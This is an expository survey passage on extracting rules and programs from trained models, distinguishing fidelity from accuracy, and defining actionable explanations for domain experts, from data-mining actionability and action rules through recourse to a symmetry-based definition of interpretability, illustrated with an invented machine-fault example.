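# Actionable explanations for domain experts from extracted rules and learned programs

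## Rules, programs and how they are taken from a trained model

Rule extraction is a family of machine-learning techniques that restate a trained model as if-then statements so that people can read it. The first method for neural networks appeared in 1988. In *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) counted 81 distinct methods in the literature. Interest declined after the 1990s and returned with deep learning. Related work produces short computer programs instead of rules.

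Researchers in both lines of work hope that domain experts can read and use the rules or the program. A domain expert is someone trained in the field that the model serves, such as a physician, a biologist or a maintenance engineer, who need not know any machine learning. An explanation is actionable if it leads its reader to a decision or change they would not otherwise have made, though the term has competing definitions.

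### What the models look like

A black-box model is one whose computation people cannot follow by reading it. For example, an engineer could read all of the thousands of weights in a neural network that classifies sensor readings as "fault" or "no fault" and still not know why it reported a fault in machine 12. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts proprietary models as black boxes, however simple they are, because outsiders cannot inspect them.

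The smallest piece of a rule is a literal, meaning one condition, such as "temperature above 80 °C". A rule joins literals with AND and attaches a prediction: "IF vibration > 7 mm/s AND temperature > 80 °C THEN fault". When every literal holds for a case, the rule fires. Rule models come in three common shapes:

- A rule set is an unordered collection: "IF vibration > 7 mm/s THEN fault. IF the machine is switched off THEN no fault. IF no rule fires THEN no fault."
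- A rule list has an order, and the reader stops at the first rule that fires: "IF the machine is switched off THEN no fault, ELSE IF vibration > 7 mm/s THEN fault, ELSE no fault."
- A decision tree is a branching series of questions: "Is vibration above 7 mm/s? If so, is temperature above 80 °C? If so, fault; on every other branch, no fault." Each path from the top of the tree to a prediction amounts to one rule.

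The last entry in the set and in the list is a default rule, which covers whatever the other rules miss.

In a rule list, a rule applies only if no earlier rule fired, even though the rule itself doesn't state this condition. Rules in a rule set have no order, so two can fire on the same case and give opposite predictions, as happens in the set above for a machine that is switched off but shaking because of its neighbour. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, measured how common such conflicts are in rule sets from two tools. They counted two rules with different predictions as conflicting if some possible case would make both fire. About half of these pairs conflicted with Orange, and 99% did with Boomer, which combines many overlapping rules to gain accuracy. When rules conflict, a tie-breaking procedure settles the prediction, so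 an expert who reads a single rule from such a set cannot tell what the model will predict. Trees avoid this problem because each case follows exactly one path.

A programmatic model is a predictor or policy written as a short program, usually in a small language made for the field. An invented example for a factory is "if more than half of the machines are free, start the shortest job; otherwise start the job with the most work left". *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) builds a language for this kind of scheduling. The language has if-else statements, five descriptions of the state of the factory (such as the share of machines that are free) and five rules of thumb that planners already use. One program that the paper's method found chooses among three of those rules of thumb. Each condition in the program is a weighted sum of all five descriptions, with weights such as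 0.79 and −1.84, and the program branches on whether the sum is above zero. Anyone can recompute that sum, but it is much less clear that a planner could say what it means.

Programs are a more general form of explanation than rules. In *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016) rewrote decision trees, rule lists and rule sets as snippets of code. They judged that the explanations stayed readable but did not test this with readers.

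A model written as if-then rules is not necessarily readable. Hayashi (2019), in *The Right Direction Needed to Develop White-Box Deep Learning*, compares two sets of rules extracted for recognising handwritten digits. The first has rules with 784 literals each, one for every pixel. The second has 65 rules with about 11 literals each and classifies 97.16% of the test images correctly. Its rules are much shorter, but their literals still describe single pixels, whereas people recognise a digit by its loops and strokes. A short rule may be no more useful to an expert than a long one if it doesn't use concepts, meaning properties that the expert has a word for and can recognise in a case.

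### Where the rules come from

Many rule models are learned directly from data, without a black box. A rule learner takes past cases (such as sensor records) with their true outcomes (whether the machine failed) and searches for rules that fit. Rule extraction uses a trained model's predictions in place of the true outcomes. The two kinds of rules look the same, but extracted rules describe the trained model, while rules learned from data describe the machines, at least as the data recorded them.

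Rules extracted from a trained network can be more accurate than rules learned directly from the data. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) ran the same rule learner on the recorded outcomes and on a network's predictions for three medical datasets. The extracted rules were more accurate in 15 of 18 comparisons, by at most three percentage points. The researchers suggest that the network smooths out noise in the recorded outcomes, which makes the rules easier to learn. They also extracted rules without the original data, by feeding the network random inputs. This reduced accuracy somewhat, from 87.6% to 83.3% in one of the heart disease comparisons.

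Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found the reverse on a dataset of medical insurance costs, using linear models in place of rules. A linear model fitted to a network's predictions matched the network closely, with an R² (the share of variation a model accounts for) of 0.92. Against the real costs it scored 0.67, while a linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78 and the network 0.87. Whether it helps to fit the simpler model to the network's predictions instead of the data therefore depends on the case, and the only way to find out is to fit both and compare.

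Extraction itself has two main routes. The simpler one only queries the network's outputs:

1. Collect inputs, either past cases or invented ones.
2. Run the network on them and record its predictions.
3. Fit a rule model to those predictions.

Pedagogical extraction needs only a model's predictions, so it works even on a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Singh and colleagues fitted their programs this way, using small variations on a single case, so each program holds only near that case. One of their short programs, for a hospital readmission model, was nearly right but did not check whether the patient was alive.

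The other route, decompositional extraction, finds the combinations of incoming signals that switch on each of the network's inner units and turns each combination into a small rule. It then merges these rules until they contain no inner units. For example, if high vibration and high temperature together switch on unit 3, and unit 3 switches on the output "fault", the merged rule is "if vibration and temperature are both high, then fault". A unit with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible input combinations, which is over a million for 20 inputs, so practical methods take shortcuts in the search. *Bern2Edge* (2026) names TREPAN as an example of the querying route and DeepRED and ECLAIRE as examples of the decompositional route; there are also hybrids.

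Programs can also come from either source. Hu and colleagues learned theirs by trial and error on scheduling problems, without guidance from a neural network, while some earlier work fitted programs to an already trained network.

### Fidelity and accuracy

People often confuse two measures of an extracted rule's quality, fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the extracted model gives the same output as the original model. Accuracy is the share in which a model's output matches the truth. Some papers add to the confusion with their terminology. For example, Kodavanti and colleagues use the term "accuracy objective" for a part of their search that measures agreement with the network, which is fidelity.

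In an invented example, a network predicts machine faults on 1,000 cases and is right on 910. An engineer extracts the rule "IF vibration > 7 mm/s AND temperature > 80 °C THEN fault" from the network, with "no fault" as the default. The rule agrees with the network on 940 cases, so its fidelity is 94%. It is right on 880, so its accuracy is 88%, compared with 91% for the network.

They disagree on 60 cases. There are only two possible outputs, so in each of those cases exactly one of them is right. The network is right 30 times more often overall (910 − 880), and that whole difference must come from the disagreements. Two numbers that add up to 60 and differ by 30 are 45 and 15. The rest of the table follows:

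| Invented example | Rule right | Rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 865 | 45 | 910 |
| Network wrong | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

If the engineer used the rule alone, it would be right 88% of the time. The 94% is how often the rule agrees with the network, whether or not they are right about the machines, so it counts the 75 cases in which both are wrong as successes. If she sided with the rule in the 60 cases where the two differ, she would be wrong in 45 of them. The disagreements are still worth her attention, because the network is wrong in 25% of them and in only 8% of the other cases.

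A rule can also have high overall fidelity but fail on the cases that matter. Suppose the network predicts a fault in 100 of the 1,000 cases. The rule "no machine ever has a fault" would have a fidelity of 90%. If the engineer's rule fires on 90 cases, 65 of which are among the network's 100, its overall fidelity is 94%, but its fidelity on the predicted faults is 65%. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists a remedy for when one class is rare, which is to calculate fidelity separately for each class.

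Rudin argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that achieves perfect fidelity by breaking the whole network down into rules. The complete list has the same accuracy as the network by construction, and the paper also offers a shorter list that is easier to read but loses some fidelity. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) instead describes networks designed so that, under certain conditions, a logical formula can replace them exactly.

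For everything else, fidelity is an estimate from a sample of cases. Proving that a rule holds for every possible input is much harder. Wurm (2025) showed in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that this problem is co-NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently for all large networks.

A rule can also match a model's outputs without matching its reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-offending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her datasets, so a rule about race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model never uses race. The engineer's network might likewise respond to the age of the bearings rather than to temperature, which may simply rise with age. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that an open language model that matched a closed one's predictions did not necessarily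 rely on the same parts of the input. This seems a more serious problem than the 60 disagreements, because the engineer can find those by running both models but can't tell from the outputs whether the rule gives the wrong reason in the other 940 cases.

### What an expert might do with the rule

How much any of this matters depends on what the engineer wants the rule for. There are at least five possibilities:

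- She could accept or override a single prediction. If the rule cites temperature and she knows that the sensor is broken, she can ignore the alarm. The best evidence here comes from experiments in which experts decide real or realistic cases with and without the explanation.
- She could correct the model, say by having it retrained without the broken sensor. This requires the rule to reflect the network's actual reasons, so fidelity tests are relevant but not enough. A better test is whether the model improves after the correction.
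- She could change a procedure, for example by cooling any machine that starts to vibrate. This only works if heat helps to cause the faults. Fidelity and accuracy are both silent on causes, and the useful evidence is a report of what happened after the change.
- She could form a hypothesis about why bearings fail, and test it. Ratings from other experts can show whether the idea is plausible or new to them. Only the follow-up test shows whether it is true.
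- She could use the rule in place of the network. Then fidelity hardly matters. What counts is accuracy on new cases, here 30 more errors per 1,000 in exchange for a rule that fits on a card, and whether people who learn the rule apply it correctly, which experiments with learners can measure.

Experts do not necessarily want all five. Practitioners interviewed for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) said that explanations become critical when the decision-maker and the model disagree, which is the situation in the first item. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of child-welfare screeners working with a risk model, found no sign of the second item. Screeners who thought the model was wrong about a case tended to disregard the model and move on. They had little time and were analysing every case themselves anyway.

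Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue that researchers should evaluate explanations against a stated use. An engineer debugging a model may insist on a faithful explanation, while someone making a quick decision may accept a less faithful one that is shorter. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) formalizes this idea. Researchers specify the action that the explanation is meant to inform and a measure of how well the action turns out, then score the explanation by how much it improves that measure. For debugging, the action is repairing the model, and the measure is the repaired model's performance on test data.

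Liao and colleagues also use an older three-way division of evaluation methods, by Doshi-Velez and Kim. The most demanding kind tests people on the real task, a less demanding kind tests them on a simplified task, and the least demanding uses no people and relies on calculated proxies such as fidelity or the number of literals. Even in medicine, studies with suitable participants are scarcer than the talk of helping experts suggests. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 274 papers on explanations of all kinds in healthcare applications and kept 82. They excluded 84 because they had no user study, and another 18 because the participants lacked the relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who assessed breast cancer predictions.

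## Definitions of an actionable explanation

Data-mining researchers were using the word "actionable" by the mid-1990s because their programs found far more rules in large databases than anyone could read. *Unexpectedness as a Measure of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery* (Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin, 1997) cites a run on about 30,000 census records that produced over 20,000 rules, with obvious ones at the top of the list. One way to choose which rules to show a manager or a doctor was to pick those the reader could act on.

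### Benefit and surprise

In *The Interestingness of Deviations*, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Matheus (1994) measured how interesting a finding was by the estimated benefit of an action someone could take in response. Their system, KEFIR, looked for unusual changes in healthcare data, such as a jump in costs. Each type of finding came with recommended actions, and a domain expert estimated how likely each action was to work. KEFIR selected the action most likely to work and calculated the savings from bringing the figure back to normal. A prototype processed all the healthcare data of GTE, an American telephone company, according to *KEFIR* (KDnuggets).

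This approach suits the machine-fault rule ("IF vibration > 7 mm/s AND temperature > 80 °C THEN fault") if an expert can supply the costs and the repair's success rate, which neither the rule nor the network behind it contains. For example, if a breakdown costs €5,000 and new bearings prevent it 60% of the time, acting on the rule is worth about €3,000 per machine, minus the price of the bearings. The engineer can then compare this value with that of other rules.

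Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, thought KEFIR's method was too specific to one domain, because somebody has to sort every possible finding into a small number of types and attach actions to each. They wanted a more general account, and distinguished objective measures of a rule's interest, which depend only on the rule and the data, from subjective measures, which also depend on the reader. For example, a pattern that points to insider trading matters far more to a financial regulator than to most other people. A rule can interest a particular reader because it is unexpected or because it is actionable, meaning that the reader can act on it to their advantage.

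Their examples, from university course evaluations, show that neither actionability nor unexpectedness implies the other. If students consistently rate Professor X lower than the course itself, the head of department can encourage X to work on presentation. This pattern is actionable, and it is also unexpected because instructors usually score higher than their courses. Another good set of ratings for the popular Professor Y is expected, but the head can use it to nominate Y for a teaching award. A response rate of only 8% for a course is unexpected, but the head can do nothing about it.

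Silberschatz and Tuzhilin then set actionability aside and formalized only surprise. They represent the reader's knowledge as a list of beliefs. Hard beliefs are ones that no evidence can change, such as that the students who fill in a form cannot outnumber the students enrolled. If a pattern contradicts one of these, the data must be wrong. Each soft belief has a probability, which new evidence raises or lowers by Bayes' rule. The interest of a pattern p is the sum, over all soft beliefs, of the proportional change in probability:

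interest(p) = Σ |P(belief, given p) − P(belief before p)| / P(belief before p)

For example, suppose the head of department is 85% sure that instructors generally outscore their courses. A new report in which the instructor outscores the course has a 62% probability if the belief is true and 42% if it is false. This report raises the head's confidence to 89%, so its interest is about 0.05. A report with the opposite result, and with those two probabilities swapped, lowers the head's confidence to 79%. Its interest is about 0.07, so the surprising report scores higher.

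*Discovery of Actionable Patterns in Databases* (Adomavicius and Tuzhilin, 1997) repeats the reasons that Silberschatz and Tuzhilin gave in a follow-up paper for using surprise in place of actionability. To define which patterns are actionable, someone must list every action available in the application, match actions to patterns, and keep the list and the matches up to date as circumstances change, whereas defining surprise requires only a list of beliefs. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin also believed that most unexpected patterns are actionable and most actionable patterns are unexpected. If so, surprise would be a decent stand-in for actionability, but they stated this belief in a footnote, without data.

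The stand-in can fail for the machine-fault rule. An experienced engineer already expects hot, shaking machines to break down, so the rule hardly changes her beliefs and scores near zero, even though she might use it every day to decide which machine to stop.

The same rule can become interesting when compared with a different belief. Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin replaced the probabilities with logical contradiction, which they considered simpler to apply. Suppose the engineer believes "IF the last service was this month THEN no fault". The machine-fault rule is unexpected relative to this belief if enough recently serviced machines are both hot and shaking, and most of those develop faults. This gives her something to investigate, perhaps the quality of the servicing.

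Adomavicius and Tuzhilin proposed organizing actions into a tree. A supermarket manager's tree might branch from "stocking" to "what to buy and when" to "based on customer demographics". The manager attaches rules, or searches that find rules, to each branch, for example about which products families with small children buy. The tree makes the list of actions easier to build and maintain. They found the meaning of an action too subjective and too different from one application to the next, so they left it to the user to decide which rules belong with which action. A rule is therefore actionable in their approach because an expert has already matched it to an action.

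### Action rules

Ras and Wieczorkowska (2000), in *Action-Rules*, built the proposed change into the rule itself. They divide attributes into stable ones, which a bank cannot change, such as a customer's age, and flexible ones, which it can, such as an interest rate. Their algorithm looks for two ordinary rules that are compatible on the stable attributes but predict different outcomes. The difference between the two rules' flexible attributes becomes the recommendation. Later papers write the result as:

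[ω ∧ (α → β)] ⇒ (φ → ψ)

Here ω stands for the conditions that stay fixed, α → β for the change in flexible attributes, and φ → ψ for the desired change in outcome.

To build one for the factory, the engineer checks what happened in her 1,000 cases. In 90 of them the machine vibrated above 7 mm/s and ran above 80 °C, and 63 of those ended in a fault. In another 120 the machine also vibrated above 7 mm/s but stayed at or below 80 °C, and 90 of those ended without a fault. She treats vibration as stable, because she can't change it without taking the machine apart, and temperature as flexible, because she can fit a fan.

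The usual measures of an ordinary rule's strength are support and confidence. Support is the share of all cases that match both the rule's conditions and its prediction. Confidence is the share of the cases matching its conditions that also match its prediction. Ras and Wieczorkowska did not extend these measures to action rules. Tzacheva, Sankar and colleagues (2016), in *Support Confidence and Utility of Action Rules Triggered by Meta-Actions*, describe how later papers did so, in several versions. Oueslati, Laberge and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning*, use the smaller of the two supports and the product of the two confidences:

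| Rule, for machines vibrating above 7 mm/s | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80 °C ⇒ fault | 63/1,000 = 6.3% | 63/90 = 70% |
| At or below 80 °C ⇒ no fault | 90/1,000 = 9% | 90/120 = 75% |
| Cool from above 80 °C to 80 °C or below ⇒ fault becomes no fault | smaller of the two = 6.3% | 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% |

Oueslati and colleagues explain the product by pairing cases. Pairing every hot machine with every cool one gives 90 × 120 = 10,800 pairs, and in 5,670 of them, or 52.5%, the hot machine failed and the cool one did not. The figure therefore compares different machines and isn't the probability that cooling a particular machine would prevent its fault.

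An action rule is also practical only if users can change the attributes it treats as flexible. *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (2024) applies action rules to improving scientific articles, with the research area as a stable attribute and grammar, rigor and novelty among the flexible ones. An author can fix grammar quickly, but there is no known procedure for raising novelty. Oueslati and colleagues, who mine rules for reducing software bugs, allowed changes only to the ten code measurements that had varied most in the past, assuming that developers can change what they have changed before.

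A rule may not show how to change an attribute, even a truly flexible one. In a test on 20,000 bank records, Ras and Wieczorkowska found a rule that moves customers to a more profitable class if an attribute called A75 drops from above 640.50 to 640.50 or below. To use it, a bank manager would need to know what A75 is and how to lower it. Tzacheva and colleagues use "meta-actions" to mean the things people do to change an attribute, such as replacing a course textbook to improve teaching scores. In *Mining Actionable Patterns by Role Models* (2006), Wang, Jiang and Tuzhilin define a pattern as actionable if it describes a group that someone can move towards another group with better results. In their method, as Tzacheva and colleagues describe it, an expert fills in a table of how each action affects each attribute. The engineer's table might show that a fan lowers only the temperature, whereas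 running the machine more slowly lowers both the temperature and the vibration.

### Recourse for the person affected

In research on algorithmic recourse, an explanation is actionable if it helps a person affected by a model's decision understand what to change to get a different outcome in future. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this definition and gives the example of someone who needs to increase their income to get a loan. Some versions of the definition also require that the change be feasible for that person.

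In a factory version, an insurer uses the network to decide which machines to cover and refuses one that vibrates at 9 mm/s and runs at 85 °C. If the extracted rule matches the network here, the owner learns that the insurer would cover the machine if it ran at 80 °C or below. The owner doesn't need any expertise to use this explanation. Unlike the engineer, who wanted fewer faults, the owner wants a different output from the network.

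### When the rule records an association

Both approaches can fail when the rule records an association and not a cause. Suppose that worn bearings cause both heat and faults, and that the heat itself is harmless. The vibrating machines from the worked example might then break down like this:

| Invented example | Above 80 °C | At or below 80 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Old bearings | 60 of 75 failed (80%) | 8 of 10 failed (80%) |
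| New bearings | 3 of 15 failed (20%) | 22 of 110 failed (20%) |
| All | 63 of 90 failed (70%) | 30 of 120 failed (25%) |

Overall, the cool machines fail much less often. But whether they are hot or cool, 80% of the machines with old bearings and 20% of those with new bearings fail, so fitting fans would not reduce failures. The action rule still has a support of 6.3% and a confidence of 52.5%, because neither calculation includes the bearings.

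Work on action rules has often blurred this distinction. Ras and Wieczorkowska write that if a customer's attributes change as the rule describes, the customer's profit ranking will change too. Tzacheva and colleagues mined mammography records for rules that suggest ways to "re-classify breast tumors from malignant to benign". But a tumor's appearance on a scan is evidence of whether it is malignant, and changing that appearance would not make the tumor benign.

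Oueslati and colleagues are more careful in places. They never gave their plans to developers and only compared them with past code changes, so they say they cannot claim that any plan causes fewer bugs. Yet they state in their summary of results that applying the recommended actions will make the desired outcome 43% more likely. The plans' median overlap score of 95% measures how closely they match the changes developers later made anyway. The score is good evidence that the plans are realistic, but much weaker evidence that following them reduces bugs.

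Dasht Bozorgi, Teinemaa and colleagues (2020), in *Process Mining Meets Causal Machine Learning*, tried to separate cause from association in the records of 31,509 loan applications at a Dutch lender. One of their action rules proposes a longer repayment period for customers with low credit scores, from 6–48 months to 97–120 months, so that more of them accept the loan offer. It has a confidence of 76%. They treated such rules only as a source of candidate changes and checked each change separately:

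1. Take the proposed change, such as the longer repayment period, and discard the rest of the rule.
2. Divide past customers into subgroups by their recorded attributes, using a decision tree that penalizes splits where customers with and without the change are unevenly spread.
3. In each subgroup, subtract the acceptance rate of customers without the change from the rate of customers with it. The difference is called uplift.

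The check made the advice more specific. Contest entrants who analyzed the same records recommended repayment periods of over 120 months for winning customers in general. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues estimated an uplift of only 8% from that change when the initial withdrawal was above €10,000.

Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues' method would adjust for the worn bearings if the factory had recorded the bearings' age, but it can't adjust for a cause that is missing from the records. They recommend a randomized test before anyone uses the rules. For the engineer, that means fitting fans to a random half of the hot machines and comparing fault rates.

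Recourse can also fail by getting the owner cover without making the machine safer. The insurer's decision depends on the network, so if the network responds to temperature, the owner who fits a fan will get cover. But if the machine has old bearings, the insurer has agreed to cover a machine with an 80% chance of failing. If the network responds to the age of the bearings instead, the fan won't change the decision. So the owner needs to know what drives the network's output, and the insurer and the engineer need to know what causes faults.

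### Insights that guide decisions

In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed a broader definition for research on explaining neural networks in general. They call such research actionable if its insights about an AI model inform or guide actions toward aims outside interpretability. An action is again a decision that people would not have made otherwise, such as a developer's decision to retrain a model or a doctor's decision to overrule one.

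They grade actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action is useful. "The rule could inform maintenance" would score low on both. "Fit a fan to every machine that vibrates above 7 mm/s and keep it below 80 °C" is concrete but untested. It would score high on validation only if the factory tried it and faults fell, and they wouldn't fall if worn bearings were the cause.

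This improves on action rules, which can have high support and confidence even if no one has tried the action. But the basic definition still allows a misleading explanation to count as actionable. If a misleading rule leads an engineer to buy fans, it meets the definition, because she has made a decision she would not otherwise have made, toward an aim outside interpretability. Only the validation scale distinguishes her case from a successful one.

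Orgad and colleagues give three criteria for people who use a model's outputs, including domain experts. The most direct is task improvement, which is whether people decide better or faster with the explanation, or rely on the model more appropriately. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that explanations do not reliably help. Donald Michie's related "ultra-strong" criterion for machine learning is demanding because it requires people to perform better with the explanation than they would by studying the data alone.

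An explanation is understandable if it fits the reader's existing concepts. One that doesn't can be unusable even if it describes the model correctly. Some benchmarks test understandability by comparing explanations with established ideas in a field, such as a clinical score for organ failure. The machine-fault rule should be understandable to engineers, because they already think in terms of vibration and temperature.

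An explanation meets the remaining criterion, reliability, if it stays much the same when researchers change the random seed or slightly alter the input. If a second extraction run moved the threshold from 80 °C to 65 °C, or replaced temperature with the age of the bearings, the engineer would have good reason to doubt both versions.

Orgad and colleagues also distinguish between the needs of different audiences. They say domain experts want to check a model's reasoning and refine their own workflows, so they need explanations that use the features of their field. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a map of active pixels doesn't show. Developers need things like an analysis of individual training examples or a method for removing an unwanted behavior. The position paper argues for these needs but doesn't measure them.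 The behavior of the child-welfare screeners in *Sibyl* suggests that checking a model's reasoning is not always a priority for experts.

Some researchers object to making actionability the goal. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, has argued for curiosity-driven work on the grounds that no one can yet tell which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree. They want the field to track actionability as a yardstick, without requiring every project to deliver something practical right away.

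Their reply concedes a lot, and one of their examples supports Bau. They place a 2021 study of how language models store information in the lowest category, with no specific action and nothing to validate, yet credit it with motivating later methods for editing what models know. A reviewer scoring that study for actionability in 2021 would have undervalued it. Bau's argument is a weaker defense of extracted rules that researchers present as help for engineers or doctors, because researchers can test now whether those rules are useful.

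### Two senses of "actionable"

So far, "actionable" has described explanations that an engineer, a bank manager or an insurance customer can act on. Some researchers also call a definition of interpretability actionable if a model designer can derive requirements from it, build a model to meet them and test whether it does. The 2026 proposal to define interpretability by four symmetries uses the word this way.

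A designer can do much more with a specific requirement, such as "raising the vibration must never lower the predicted risk of a fault", than with a general definition, such as "an interpretable model is one that people can understand". The specific requirement is an example of monotonicity, a property that a designer can build into the model and check by computation, without asking any engineers.

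A model can satisfy the designer's definition without giving the expert anything to act on. The network could be monotonic in vibration and still leave the engineer with no idea whether to buy a fan or replace the bearings. Conversely, a rule she learned from an older colleague may get the right machine stopped in time, even if no one has ever checked it against a formal definition. Researchers can use mathematics and computation to show that a model meets a designer's definition, but to show that an explanation helps experts, they have to study what experts do with it.

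## Four symmetries proposed as a definition of interpretability

*Position: Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model is interpretable to a particular person if it satisfies four symmetries. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves a stated property unchanged, as a quarter turn does with the look of a square. This position paper, which first appeared in January and was revised in June, is mainly for people who design models. It consists of definitions, small examples and arguments, and the team did not test any of it on users.

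*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* criticizes definitions like the one Kim, Khanna and Koyejo suggested in 2016, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Suppose someone asks the engineer from the factory to build an interpretable fault detector. She can't work out from this definition how many rules are too many, which sensor readings to leave out, or how many predictions a user must get right before the detector passes. In the conference abstract, the team says such definitions don't explain how to test formally for interpretability or design for it. The team hopes that formal conditions could also help verify that a model complies with safety regulations.

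The idea of using symmetries comes from the mathematician Felix Klein, who in the nineteenth century proposed describing each geometry by the transformations that leave its properties unchanged. Barbiero and colleagues write their conditions in category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. A reader can follow most of the argument knowing only one concept from it, the commuting diagram, which is a drawing where two routes from the same start to the same end always give the same result.

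### Inference equivariance

A model satisfies inference equivariance if the user can correctly predict its outputs by simulating how it decides. The team had already made this their whole definition of interpretability a year earlier. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, illustrate it with a model that receives two numbers for each of three pictured digits and returns a third number. The numbers mean nothing to a person until someone translates them. Suppose X₁ stands for "one", X₂ for "red" and Y for "even":

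| X₁ ("one") | X₂ ("red") | Model's output Y ("even") |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no) | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) |
| 0 (no) | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) |
| 1 (yes) | 0 (no) | 0 (no) |

There are two routes from the numbers in the middle row to an answer in words:

- Predict, then translate. The model turns (0, 0) into 1, which translates as "even".
- Translate, then predict. (0, 0) translates as "not a one and not red", and a person who knows that the digits are all zeros and ones concludes "even".

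If m is the model, τ the translation and h a mental model that the user has or could form, the condition is:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)), for every possible input x

The position paper applies the same idea to models that output probabilities. The condition compares the user's predictions with the model's outputs, not with the truth, so a user who can predict every mistake of a very inaccurate model satisfies it.

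Inference equivariance is therefore closely related to fidelity. The engineer's extracted rule agreed with the network on 940 of 1,000 cases, so if she applies the rule in her head, she will predict the network's output 94% of the time. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* treats interpretability as a spectrum and would call the network partly interpretable to her. The position paper requires the equation to hold for every input, so a single disagreement is enough for the network to fail its definition. The rule, treated as a separate model, can still meet that definition because she can simulate it perfectly. On this definition, rule extraction gives an expert an interpretable model to use alongside the network but doesn't make the network itself more interpretable.

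Barbiero and colleagues consider a user's ability to predict a model's outputs essential but insufficient, for three reasons that motivate the other symmetries. Nobody can check every input of a realistic model. Some translations between the model's variables and human words don't work. And a user might predict the outputs correctly without understanding how the model behaves internally.

### Information invariance

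Checking every input is impractical even for a tiny image. A 10-by-10 image whose pixels are either black or white has 100 pixels, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. (The team exaggerates by comparing this number to the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10⁸⁰. The image would need to be about 17 by 17 to have that many possibilities.) Checking only the training images is feasible, but it gives no guarantee for new ones.

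Information invariance requires the model to keep only the information that is sufficient for its task. In the formal version, the model first compresses the input X into a smaller description Z and then predicts the output Y from Z alone. The compression has to meet two conditions:

- H(Z) ≪ H(X). H is entropy, which measures how much information it takes to describe something, so Z must be much simpler than X.
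- I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X). I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Z must therefore be as useful as X for predicting Y.

X therefore adds no information about Y once Z is known, which the team writes as I(Y; X | Z) = 0. For example, if a network reads 100 on-off signals from a machine but its output depends only on whether the machine is hot and whether it is shaking, Z has two yes-or-no entries. The engineer needs to check only four combinations instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and each check covers every machine with that combination.

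Barbiero and colleagues use this symmetry to exclude feature attribution, a popular family of methods that score how much each input contributed to a prediction, often as a heat map over an image. These methods work on the original inputs and don't guarantee that any smaller description contains all and only the relevant information. Suppose a heat map of the 10-by-10 picture highlights 12 pixels. The user can't conclude that the other 88 are irrelevant, because a different picture might produce a different map, so the heat map doesn't help her predict what the model will do in general.

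Methods that select a few features, such as sparse decision trees, can satisfy information invariance by design. According to the team, deep neural networks can too, because their inner layers compress the input. A network that nobody can read may therefore satisfy this condition even when a heat map made to explain it does not. The remaining symmetries are meant to address this problem, since the compressed description inside a network is usually a list of numbers with no meaning to a person.

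### Concept-closure invariance

A bad translation of the model's variables into words can lose information the user needs. In the digit example, if both X₁ = 0 and X₁ = 1 translate as "yes, it is a one", the user can't distinguish some digits that the model calls even from others that it doesn't, so she can't predict the output, however well she reasons.

Barbiero and colleagues need a definition of a concept to say which translations are sound, and they take one from formal concept analysis and related work in logic. A concept pairs a set of words T with a set of objects M. M contains exactly the objects that fit every word in T, and T contains exactly the words that fit every object in M. "Closure" here means that going from the words to the objects and back returns the same words.

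Suppose a collection has three pictures, a red 0, a red 1 and a blue 0, and the words "red", "zero" and "even". The word "red" fits two pictures, and it is the only word that fits both, so the two pictures and the word form a concept. The word "zero" fits the red 0 and the blue 0, but "even" fits both of them too. Neither "zero" nor "even" is a concept alone in this collection, because they fit the same pictures. Adding a picture of a 2 would make "even" a concept alone, but the concept with "zero" would still include "even", because every zero is even.

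A translation is sound if it preserves concepts, meaning that any object that fits the original word also fits the translated one. In the team's example, translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because the same objects are black and *noir*. Translating it as "un" (one) is unsound because some black objects are not ones.

The machines with worn bearings show how strict this requirement is. Suppose an inner unit of the network switches on when the bearings are old, and an analyst labels it "hot". Of the 210 strongly vibrating machines, 75 had old bearings and ran hot, and 110 had new bearings and ran cool, so the label is correct for 185 of them, or 88%. It is wrong for the other 25, of which 10 had old bearings and ran cool, and 15 had new bearings and ran hot. The translation is therefore unsound, and an engineer who relied on it would buy fans instead of replacing the bearings.

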